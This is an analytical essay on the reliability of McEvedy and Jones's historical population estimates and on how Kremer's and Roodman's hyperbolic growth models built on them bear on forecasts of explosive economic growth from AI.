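# McEvedy and Jones's Population Estimates and Forecasts of Explosive Growth from AI

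## How McEvedy and Jones arrived at their figures

Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) gives population figures for countries from 400 BC and for the world from 10,000 BC. The economist Michael Kremer used it for most of the population series in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), where he argued that through most of history population grew faster the larger it was. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman applied the idea to gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. His model puts the median date of infinite output at 2047. Some writers on AI treat this long acceleration as a reason to expect explosive growth, defined as GWP growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate.

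The argument depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. If 5 million people double every 1,000 years, there are 10 million after 1,000 years, 20 million after 2,000 and 40 million after 3,000. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size. If the rate is strictly proportional to size and 5 million people again take 1,000 years to double, the percentage growth rate is twice as high at 10 million, so the next doubling takes 500 years, then 250, then 125. If this continued indefinitely, the doubling times would add up to 2,000 years, and the population would pass every finite number within that time. No real population can do that, so a hyperbolic trend must eventually stop.

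In a comment on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman put both kinds of growth into more or less this formula:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is population or GWP, and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if the exponent B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Kremer's case of strict proportion is B = 1. Each doubling of y divides the doubling time by 2^B, so with B at 0.5 the doublings in the example would take 1,000, 707, 500 and 354 years, and the curve would reach infinity after about 3,400 years instead of 2,000. Estimating B requires growth rates from times when there were few people as well as times when there were many. Kremer's rates for the times with few people come largely from the Atlas.

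### Four million people in 10,000 BC

Nobody counted anybody in 10,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones got their figure from geography and zoology, starting with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. They took its range to be the Old World south of latitude 50° north, without Australia, which comes to 68 million square kilometres. They supposed that a quarter of this was habitable and that every 10 square kilometres of habitable land held one person:

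68 million km² × 1/4 × 1/10 = 1.7 million people

McEvedy and Jones put the density of early humans at a tenth of the gorilla's, which is about one per square kilometre. Gorillas eat only plants, whereas McEvedy and Jones judged early humans to be at least half carnivorous when they had the chance. Only a few per cent of the energy passes up each step of the food chain, so the same land feeds fewer meat-eaters. As a check, they pointed to peoples who still lived by hunting and gathering in modern times, chiefly Aboriginal Australians, whose densities were similar. They kept the same density for *Homo sapiens*. By 10,000 BC people had also spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory, and the weather had improved. Together these changes somewhat more than doubled the estimated population, from 1.7 million to a little under 4 million.

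Every factor in this multiplication is uncertain. If McEvedy and Jones had assumed that half the range was habitable, their estimate would have been nearly 8 million. If they had instead assumed one person per 20 square kilometres, it would have been nearly 2 million. They acknowledged that for the very earliest periods one can talk only of orders of magnitude.

### From 5000 BC to 1000 BC

The book's Global Overview covers the next period in a single paragraph. McEvedy and Jones write that until 5000 BC farmers worked too little land to affect the world total. They then have the population growing by nearly 50% in the fifth millennium BC and by roughly 100% in each of the next three, adding "according to us" in brackets. Kremer lists the corresponding totals as 5 million in 5000 BC, then 7, 14, 27 and 50 million at thousand-year intervals. In McEvedy and Jones's account, the doubling time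 fell from 1,000 years to 500 around 1000 BC, with the arrival of iron, and the total reached 100 million in 500 BC.

The regional chapters give figures for the same millennia, which also rise in round steps. Europe has a little over 2 million people in 3000 BC, 5 million in 2000 BC and 10 million in 1000 BC. China proper has 2 million in 3000 BC, a million of them farmers near the lower Yellow River and a million food-gatherers everywhere else. The earliest estimate in that chapter's bibliography, however, is another historian's "educated guess" for about 1100 BC. It is hard to tell whether McEvedy and Jones derived the millennial growth rates from the regional figures or the regional figures from the rates, but neither is based on a count.

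A gain of 100% in every millennium is exponential growth, so the growth rate in the Atlas barely changes between 4000 and 1000 BC. The acceleration comes from McEvedy and Jones raising the rate at about 5000, 4000 and 1000 BC. They had archaeological reasons for this, since farming spread and then iron tools did. But a curve that fits these points well is fitting a few judgements about how farming and iron should have affected population.

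### Censuses, armies and elephants

For later dates, some places have real evidence. Ancient China and Rome both took censuses, as Roodman notes in defence of the figures. The earliest surviving Chinese count is of households, for AD 2. Results of some kind survive from twenty-one enumerations between then and 1194, and McEvedy and Jones trust them for the order of magnitude. The first count they call reliable dates from 1393. They put the world's population in AD 1 at 170 million, well below most rival estimates. About 50 million of those people were in China proper, so nearly a third of the total is based on something like a real count.

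India had perhaps 30 to 50 million people at that time, and none of its ancient counts seem to survive. Historians have to apply multipliers to unreliable records of, in McEvedy and Jones's words, "villages, monasteries, armies and elephants". Their line for India climbs smoothly while their line for China is full of notches, and they suspect that this is only because China has better records. For Mongolia before modern times, they had one useful number, the 129,000 men in Genghis Khan's army.

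In their introduction, McEvedy and Jones admit that their commentary gives little indication of how reliable each figure is, because prose full of "maybe" and "perhaps" is tedious to read. They describe the early curves as a sort of null hypothesis, and say that consistency between them is comforting but doesn't prove them right. "But we haven't just pulled figures out of the sky," they write. "Well, not often." They say that after trying every fuzzy approach to a classical or early medieval population, the answer is usually "fairly certain within an order of magnitude". Taken at face value, that is a very weak guarantee, because their own world total rises by a factor of 8.5 between 1000 BC and AD 1500, so an error of one order of magnitude would be larger than all the growth over that period. The world totals are presumably more accurate than that, at least for the past thousand years,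 where McEvedy and Jones were reassured by the close agreement among earlier authorities.

### Three cycles

McEvedy and Jones saw three cycles in their numbers rather than one long curve. In each cycle, population rose, then growth slowed and population levelled off, though the third cycle was still under way. The totals below are from the Atlas, as Kremer lists them, and the growth rates are calculated from those totals.

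| Date | World total (millions) | Growth per year since the row above | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | | |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.004% | |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.03% | Primary |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 0.07% | Primary |
| 2000 BC | 27 | 0.07% | Primary |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.06% | Primary |
| 500 BC | 100 | 0.14% | Primary |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.11% | Primary |
| AD 200 | 190 | 0.06% | Primary |
| AD 400 | 190 | 0 | |
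| AD 600 | 200 | 0.03% | Medieval |
| AD 1000 | 265 | 0.07% | Medieval |
| AD 1200 | 360 | 0.15% | Medieval |
| AD 1400 | 350 | −0.01% | Medieval |
| AD 1500 | 425 | 0.19% | Modernization |
| AD 1600 | 545 | 0.25% | Modernization |
| AD 1700 | 610 | 0.11% | Modernization |
| AD 1800 | 900 | 0.39% | Modernization |
| AD 1900 | 1,625 | 0.59% | Modernization |

McEvedy and Jones call the rise of the farming societies of Europe, North Africa and mainland Asia the primary cycle. It ended at about the same time in the Roman and Chinese empires. They considered a change of climate as the cause but guessed against it, because Mediterranean Europe lost more people than the colder north. They thought it more likely that the population had grown somewhat beyond what the technology of the time could support. The medieval cycle began in the sixth century, peaked at 360 million around 1200, and ended with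 the Mongol conquest of China and the plague in Europe. The cycle of modernization began in the fifteenth century. McEvedy and Jones expected the population to reach nearly 8 billion by 2025 and level off at between 8 and 9 billion towards the end of the twenty-first century. Their forecast for 2025 was close, as *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) gives a world population of 8.06 billion in 2023.

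Growth can come in cycles and still accelerate over the long run if each cycle is faster than the one before. The Atlas shows this pattern, though the acceleration is uneven. Growth peaked at 0.14% a year in the primary cycle, starting from 50 million people, and at 0.19% in the medieval cycle, in the eleventh century, starting from 265 million. The population was about five times as large, but the peak growth rate was only about a third higher. From then to the 1960s, when growth reached 2% a year, population and its growth rate both rose about elevenfold. A growth rate strictly proportional to population therefore fits the modern part of the record much better than the step from the ancient world to the medieval one.

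### Guinnane's objections

The most thorough criticism of the Atlas comes from the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. He points out that McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and that economists have nonetheless used his and Jones's country figures in some of the most cited papers of the past twenty years. Since the Atlas seldom explains how McEvedy and Jones got their figures from their sources, Guinnane worked out their methods from the text and patterns in the figures.

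One method was to start from a country's first census and work backwards. Doing this properly requires records of births, deaths and migration, which McEvedy and Jones didn't have for most countries. Burma's first colonial census dates from 1871 and the only earlier evidence is a count of houses in 1783, yet the Atlas has figures for Burma back to 400 BC. Where records were missing, they relied on round growth rates and used the same rate for places they thought similar. Of the 82 countries with figures for both AD 1 and AD 1000, 35% have populations that exactly double, and for 63% the percentage change is a multiple of 50. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia each grow by 20% in the eleventh century. In the Atlas, Afghanistan has half the population of Iran at every date before 1900.

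McEvedy and Jones also reasoned from the economy to the population, asking what kind of farming a region had and how many people it could feed. They say their estimates for Poland before the fourteenth century rest on nothing more than general ideas about likely densities. Economists then use the same figures as a stand-in for Poland's level of development. This is circular, and as Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation, "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption" that McEvedy and Jones started with. In that interview, he blamed later users more than McEvedy and Jones, whose assumptions were not unusual for the 1970s.

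McEvedy and Jones also rounded their figures. They rounded populations under 1 million to the nearest 100,000, those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and so on up to the nearest 25 million for populations over a billion. The size of the error therefore depends on the size of the population, which violates the usual statistical assumption that errors are unrelated to the true value. Rounding also makes growth rates less precise. Their figures show Portugal's population growing by 39% in the fifteenth century, but Guinnane calculates that the unrounded growth could be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

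For England, the Atlas can be compared with a better source. The historians Wrigley and Schofield worked back from the census of 1841 to 1541, using estimates of births, deaths and migration. They estimate that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.5% a year between 1600 and 1650, compared with 0.32% in the Atlas. For the next half-century they estimate a fall of 0.07% a year, compared with a rise of 0.26% in the Atlas, and for 1700 to 1750 they estimate growth of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.10%. Guinnane correctly concludes that McEvedy and Jones missed the stagnation of the late seventeenth century. But over the whole 150 years, the average growth rate is almost the same in both series, at 0.23% a year. This suggests that the Atlas's average growth rates over long intervals are more reliable than its growth rates between neighbouring dates, although England is among the best-documented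 countries, so the comparison doesn't justify trusting the figures for India in 500 BC.

### What carries over to the world totals

Guinnane criticizes regressions that treat each country as a separate observation. One of the worst faults he found comes from the way some economists have used the Atlas, which often gives a single figure for a whole region. They have split these regions into modern countries, turning 12 African regions into about 50 "countries" whose growth rates are copies of one another. This does not affect Kremer and Roodman, who use world totals. Rounding hardly matters either, since it adds at most about 3% to any world total from 10,000 BC onwards. That is trivial compared with the guesswork, although rounding can hide small changes in flat periods such as AD 200 to 400.

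The guesswork itself carries over in full for the early dates. Errors in the figures for individual countries cancel when added up only if they are independent. With 82 countries of equal size, each with a typical error of 30%, the typical error in the total is about 3% if the errors are unrelated. It is about 11% if 35% of the countries share one error because they share one guessed growth rate. Real countries are also far from equal in size. China and India together had about half the world's people in AD 1, so a large error in the figure for India causes a large error in the total.

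The figures also introduce circularity into later growth models in two ways. McEvedy and Jones inferred population density from farming methods, which is close to the Malthusian assumption that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. Kremer's model makes the same assumption, so data derived from this reasoning cannot independently support the model. The circularity is more direct for GWP. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. The early output series is therefore largely the population series converted to dollars, and that population series was itself partly a guess about the economy.

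The other form concerns the shape of the curve. McEvedy and Jones defended their low total for AD 1 partly by saying that it fits the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes" human population growth. Guinnane infers that they wanted population to grow at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. That seems too strong, since in their own account growth stops after AD 200. Still, they had a curve in mind when they chose at least one of the totals, so using those totals to test the curve's shape partly tests what they expected.

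### The same numbers under other names

The economist Angus Maddison's database of population and income per person, a standard source for long-run growth, is only partly independent of the Atlas, because many of its population figures for the years before 1500 come from there. By Guinnane's count, Maddison kept 77% of the Atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 60% of those for 1500. Some of his changes were large. He doubled Peru's population in 1000 and more than doubled that of the future United States in 1500. He kept the Atlas's figures for Africa because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process", which is a preference about economic history rather than new evidence about population.

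The Atlas is also one of the sources for HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which maps population and farmland back 12,000 years. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six population datasets, including the Atlas and HYDE, so the six are not all independent. DeLong (1998) plotted the main series together and warned that their agreement does not show that they are correct, "just that they are the same".

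Researchers still use the numbers. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) lists the Atlas in its references, along with Wikipedia's page of historical estimates. *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) starts its population reconstruction from HYDE, so it may rely indirectly on some of the Atlas's guesses.

Recent curve-fitting results depend heavily on the choice of early population series. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* starts from 4.5 million people in 10,000 BC and finds roughly exponential growth at one steady rate until 3000 BC, when its fitted line is several times higher than the Atlas's 14 million. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* uses a different compilation and finds a sharp break in the same period, with growth 4.6 times faster after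 about 4700 BC. McEvedy and Jones put their upturn at about 5000 BC because they thought farming began to have a noticeable effect on population then. Any series that takes its early totals from them will have a break near that date, whether or not population growth actually changed.

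## Kremer's test of whether growth rises with population

Kremer started from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will make twice as many inventions, and all its members can use them. Together with the Malthusian assumption, this implies that the percentage growth rate of population should be proportional to population, a prediction Kremer could check against the world totals.

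### The model

In the model, output depends on technology and the number of people, while the amount of land is fixed:

Y = A × p^a

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, and a lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A / p^(1−a), which rises with better technology and falls with crowding. The Malthusian assumption holds it at a subsistence level, m, and this determines the population:

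p = (A / m)^(1/(1−a))

Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate of 1 − a, the share of output that goes to land. At that value, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people.

People, in turn, improve the technology. If each person adds the same amount, r, to technology's growth rate, technology grows at r × p. Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, so:

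growth rate of population = c × p, where c = r / (1−a)

This is the case B = 1. A growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the population, so the yearly increase is c × p². Dividing by p² and integrating gives:

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) − c × t

The left-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero after 1/(c × p(0)) years, when p is infinite. Since c × p(0) is the starting growth rate, a population that initially grows 1% a year reaches infinity in 100 years, and one that initially grows 2% a year does so in 50.

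The growth rate is strictly proportional to population only if each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each one adds a fixed amount instead, B is about two-thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic.

Kremer expected the real population to eventually stop following the curve. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to income. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, and population growth slows.

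### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. They announced that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster meant it partly as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that such a trend could not last.

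On the curve, population doubles about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections remained fairly accurate until about 1993. A month before the predicted date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual population at around 8.3 billion. UN figures in Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026) show 8.2 billion people in 2025, 800 million more than in 2015, or about 1% growth a year.

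### Three sources in one series

Kremer gave von Foerster's curve an economic explanation and tested it on a longer series, with 38 world population totals from 1 million BC to 1990. The figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the Atlas, and those from 1920 onwards mostly from the United Nations. For dates before 10,000 BC, he used estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC.

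A difference in method between two sources could look like growth where they meet, so Kremer took the growth rate for 25,000 to 10,000 BC from Deevey alone, at 0.0031% a year. Using Deevey's total for 25,000 BC and the Atlas's 4 million for 10,000 BC would have given 0.0012%. Jones (1999) later reused the combined series in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* with only two small changes to the dates.

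Deevey's estimates are even weaker than the Atlas's, and he later called this work "not very professional". Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, objects that Deevey assumed people occupied ever more land at ever higher densities, which builds acceleration into the result. Evidence from modern hunter-gatherers suggests that people who spread into temperate regions lived at lower densities than those in the tropics. Strictly, rising area and density guarantee only that population grows. Whether the percentage growth rate also rises depends on how quickly each increases, which Deevey also had to assume.

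### The regressions

Kremer regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at the start of the period. The coefficient is the number of percentage points that an extra billion people adds to yearly growth, and it would be zero if population had no effect.

| Data | Periods | Coefficient | Standard error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full series | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| From 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
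| Full series, weighted by length of period | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| From 200 BC, weighted | 27 | 0.548 | 0.038 | 0.79 |
| Evenly spaced periods from 200 BC | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 | 0.85 |
| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 | 0.062 | 0.98 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 | 0.058 | 0.82 |

In the full series, the coefficient on population is 20 times its standard error, and the intercept is almost exactly zero, as it should be if the growth rate is strictly proportional to population. The evenly spaced periods are nearly all 200 years long. Kremer expected a higher coefficient for these periods because growth speeds up within such a long period, so the average rate is well above the rate at the start.

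The last three rows use rival population series by John Durand, Deevey and Colin Clark, and Kremer takes the similar results as a sign that his finding holds despite errors in the data. But Deevey puts the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, compared with 7 million in the Atlas. In Deevey's series, population grows by 0.07% a year from 8000 to 4000 BC and then by only 0.01% a year until AD 1, so growth slows sharply when in the Atlas it speeds up. The coefficient is nevertheless almost identical, so the regression can't be much evidence about growth in the ancient world.

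Kremer also estimated the exponent B instead of assuming it was 1. The weighted estimates were 1.03 with data to 1980 and 1.22 with data to 1960, and the unweighted estimates were 1.43 and 0.91 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.1. The two unweighted estimates were probably swapped in print, because leaving out the slowdown after 1970 should raise the exponent, as it does in the weighted estimates. All four estimates are far above zero, but Kremer advised treating them with caution because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

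### Which periods determine the coefficient

If population had followed Kremer's equation exactly, the equation would predict the same date for infinite population from every starting date. The table below applies his coefficient of 0.524, with a zero intercept, to different rows of his series. In 10,000 BC, for example, multiplying the population of 0.004 billion by 0.524 gives growth of 0.0021% a year, and dividing 1 by that rate gives about 47,700 years until population becomes infinite.

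| Start | Population (millions) | Growth per year from the equation | Growth per year in Kremer's data | Infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0021% | 0.0045% | AD 37,700 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.0037% | 0.069% | AD 23,300 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.026% | 0.14% | AD 2820 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.089% | 0.056% | AD 1120 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% | 1949 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% | 2012 |
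| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2026 |

From 1800 onwards the dates roughly agree, and the last one matches von Foerster's. The ancient dates are very different. In 4000 BC population was growing almost 19 times as fast as the equation predicts, while in AD 1 it was growing more slowly than predicted. The equation also predicts that a population of 8.3 billion will grow by more than 4% a year, about four times the recent rate.

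The fit is good despite these misses because a regression minimizes squared errors in percentage points. The error for 4000 BC is a factor of 19 but only 0.07 points, while the error for the 1950s is 0.5 points, which counts about 60 times as much when squared. With a zero intercept, the coefficient is an average of growth divided by population, with each period weighted by the square of its population. By that measure, the eight periods since 1900 have 91% of the weight in Kremer's unweighted regression, and the 21 periods before 1500 together have about 1%.

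Kremer partly addressed this by giving more weight to longer periods, reasoning that chance events average out over time. This raises the share of the periods before 1500 to about 11%, but those before AD 1 still have only 1%. He also reran the weighted regression on samples that started at the beginning of the series and ended at successively later dates. Population was a statistically significant predictor in every sample that ended after 4000 BC. Without the weights, it was not significant in samples that ended during the decline of the Roman Empire or around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, although it remained significant under a test he considered more appropriate.

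Kremer tested for a sudden change in the relationship between population and growth. He found no break at 1800 in the full series, but found one when he ended the data in 1960. The second result fits the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition at least as well as it fits continuous acceleration.

Kremer compared long averages to show that growth had risen before then. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. These figures support some acceleration. But average population was about 13 times as large in the last interval as in the one before, so if growth were strictly proportional to population, it would have been about 13 times as fast, and it only doubled.

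Birchenall fitted hyperbolic curves to parts of the same series. With data up to 200 BC, he could not reject hyperbolic growth, and his curve reached today's population in about the year 1000. With data up to 1500, he found no hyperbolic growth, and his curve gave fewer than a billion people in 2000. He also found that three constant growth rates fit the whole record well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since.

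### Kremer's defence of the data

Kremer knew the early totals were poor and argued that random errors would make his result look weaker than it is. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date to the next will look too fast. The data will then show a small population growing quickly, the opposite of what the model predicts.

The argument requires errors at different dates to be independent, but errors in the Atlas often are not, because McEvedy and Jones applied guessed growth rates over whole millennia. Suppose every total up to and including 1000 BC should be twice as high. The growth rate before 1000 BC would stay the same, but the rate from 1000 to 500 BC would fall from 0.14% a year to zero. The error in the Atlas would then have created an acceleration that supports the model.

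Kremer also argues that McEvedy and Jones did not have his model in mind. He interprets their cycles as the result of inventions, such as farming, that arrive regardless of population. If they filled gaps by assuming constant growth rates, that would also bias the data against his model. This fairly answers the charge that they assumed his conclusion. But their increases for farming and iron each came when population was larger than before, so the early data would link population and growth even if population had no effect on invention.

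He also pointed out that because early growth was so slow, even a large proportional error in it is tiny in percentage points. Errors in the ancient data therefore don't distort the coefficient much, but only because the ancient data barely affect it at all.

### Regions cut off until 1500

Even a perfect population series could not show that more people cause more invention, since technological progress might speed up by itself. Kremer thought modern data ruled out that explanation. If population had no effect, technology's growth rate would have to become about eight times as high whenever technology doubled to match the historical pattern, and nothing like that happened after the Second World War.

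Kremer tested the idea more directly by comparing regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have had more advanced technology and denser populations by 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
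|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order if population made no difference.

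The populations in this comparison also come mainly from the Atlas. Kremer cites it in his notes for the Americas and Australia, and his Old World figure is close to the Atlas's world total minus those two. The figure for Tasmania is from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Kremer noted that the Atlas's estimates for the Americas and Australia are on the low side, but the Americas would have needed about 186 million people, 13 times the Atlas's figure, to be as densely populated as the Old World. No plausible error would therefore change the order of the top three. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which Kremer attributed to Australia's deserts. The ranking by technology doesn't use the Atlas, so it is the part of his evidence that depends least on McEvedy and Jones's guesses.

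The model fits the sizes of the differences less well. To get from the density of 10,000 BC to the Old World's density in 1500, it needs a coefficient of 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the estimate from the regressions. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the number in the table. Kremer suggested that the Atlas's total for 10,000 BC might be too low. Starting from 10 million people and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, he got about 0.2.

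Birchenall argues that Eurasia's lead may have come from its geography and its better supply of plants and animals to domesticate. He considers sub-Saharan Africa a fairer comparison for the Americas, and that comparison goes against Kremer's prediction. Sub-Saharan Africa had more people and faster population growth after farming arrived, but the Americas had more large cities, including Teotihuacan, one of the ten largest in the world in AD 400. Cities are only one measure of technology, and two regions are a very small sample. Still, the Sahara never isolated Africans as completely as the oceans isolated the Americas, so Africans had some access to Eurasian inventions, which should have put them further ahead under Kremer's model.

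## Roodman's model of world output and its use in AI forecasts

Kremer's model describes population, whose growth has slowed since the 1960s. Output growth has slowed less because people have become richer, so projecting the earlier acceleration into the future requires a series for gross world product (GWP). Economists estimate GWP for early dates by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person.

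### From population to output

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, took Kremer's population estimates and inferred incomes from how fast the population grew. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. (All amounts here are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.) De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to estimate incomes back to a million BC. One version puts average income in 10,000 BC at $344 a year and world output at $1.38 billion. The version he preferred puts them at $93 and $0.37 billion, because he judged that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, and he counted this as a further fourfold rise in income since then.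 For most of history, the incomes in both versions are derived from the population estimates, so the series has no separate evidence about how rich people were.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubted that a relationship observed while the Malthusian assumption was breaking down could be used to estimate incomes from when it held. He instead used Maddison's figures for income per person, which are $400 for bare subsistence, $467 for AD 1 and $453 for AD 1000, with more frequent estimates from 1500. He set income at $400 in 10,000 BC, which gives a world output of $1.6 billion at the start of his series. Between Maddison's early dates, he assumed that income rose and fell with population.

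Roodman takes his population figures directly from the Atlas for 10,000 BC to 1400, from Maddison for 1500 to 2010, and from the United Nations after that. Kremer used the Atlas up to 1900, but the switch to Maddison makes little difference. For 1500, Roodman has 438 million people and Kremer has 425 million, and many of Maddison's country figures for that year come from the Atlas. In Roodman's preferred series, 21 of the 36 dates rely directly on the Atlas for population.

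Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, population in this series rises 42-fold while income per person rises only 17%. The assumption about income probably causes at least one error. Income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

### A growth equation with random shocks

Roodman's model adds two terms to the formula g = s × y^B:

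growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. Its fitted value is a loss of about 0.003% a year, too small to distinguish from zero. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. They have lasting effects because growth depends on GWP. With B at 0.55, a plague that halved output would also cut the growth rate by about a third, so the economy would take longer to recover. The shocks also get larger as growth gets faster.

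Roodman fitted the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make the whole recorded GWP series most probable. Given a set of these values and GWP at one date, the model assigns a probability to every possible GWP at the next date. The method can handle gaps of 5,000 years and of nine years in the same series. To compare it with the least-squares method that Kremer used, Roodman simulated histories in which B was 0.552 and estimated B from them with both methods. Both came close to the true value on average, but the least-squares estimates were almost three times as scattered.

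He fitted the model to four versions of the series:

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B | Median date of infinite GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC | Every year | 0.518 | 2060 |
| 1 million BC | Every ten years | 0.630 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BC | Every year | 0.429 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.552 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. He thinks that language, which evolved 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread, so older data may follow different rules. Yearly data also contain booms followed by slowdowns, which could lower B. In all four versions, hyperbolic growth fits the data much better than exponential growth does. The same method applied to population alone gives a B of 0.558, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and a median date of 2175.

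The 2047 date has a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. That range assumes the model is correct and measures only how precisely the data determine the median. The median dates from the four versions alone span 32 years.

Roodman also simulated history from 10,000 BC. Half the simulated economies reached infinity by 1527, but that median has a standard error of 3,263 years. Roodman shows one that explodes by 3000 BC and others that have not exploded by AD 5000. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This match is less impressive than it sounds because he had fitted the model to the same history.

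### How the model treats the ancient figures

Roodman allowed for error in the historical estimates by using error ranges from HYDE, a historical database that itself draws on the Atlas. The ranges are ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for AD 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. He gave less weight to the less certain dates, so the earliest dates get about a third as much weight as the most recent.

Even with this discount, the 20 intervals that end in 1400 or earlier have about 44% of the total weight, compared with about 1% for the periods before 1500 in Kremer's main regression. The Atlas's guesses therefore affect Roodman's B far more than they affected Kremer's coefficient.

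Roodman also tested the forecast by raising all the GWP figures in proportion to their uncertainty, which multiplied the figure for 10,000 BC by 2.7 and hardly changed the modern ones. B rose to 0.616 and the median date moved to 2043. When he lowered the figures in the same way, B fell to 0.492 and the date moved to 2050. The forecast therefore changes little if the early totals are all too high or all too low. The test leaves the timing of early growth almost unchanged, so it does not show what would happen if McEvedy and Jones had put an acceleration in the wrong millennium.

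### Where the model fits badly

To find out which periods broke with earlier history, Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, then simulated the economy forward to that date. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations that started in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fitted data included some industrial growth. The four figures from 1990 to 2019 were all at low percentiles.

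If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly, with no runs of high or low values. Three very high values followed later by a run of low ones look more like a one-off transition, in which growth jumps to a new rate and stays there. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

The forecast date for infinite output has also become later as data have been added. Roodman got a median of 2031 using the series only up to 2000, and adding the next 19 years of data made the median 16 years later. With De Long's output figures up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

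### Growth since 2019

For 2019, when GWP was $73.6 trillion, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, whereas actual growth had averaged 3.6% over the previous nine years. The equation can be this far off because it calculates growth from the size of the economy without using its recent growth rate.

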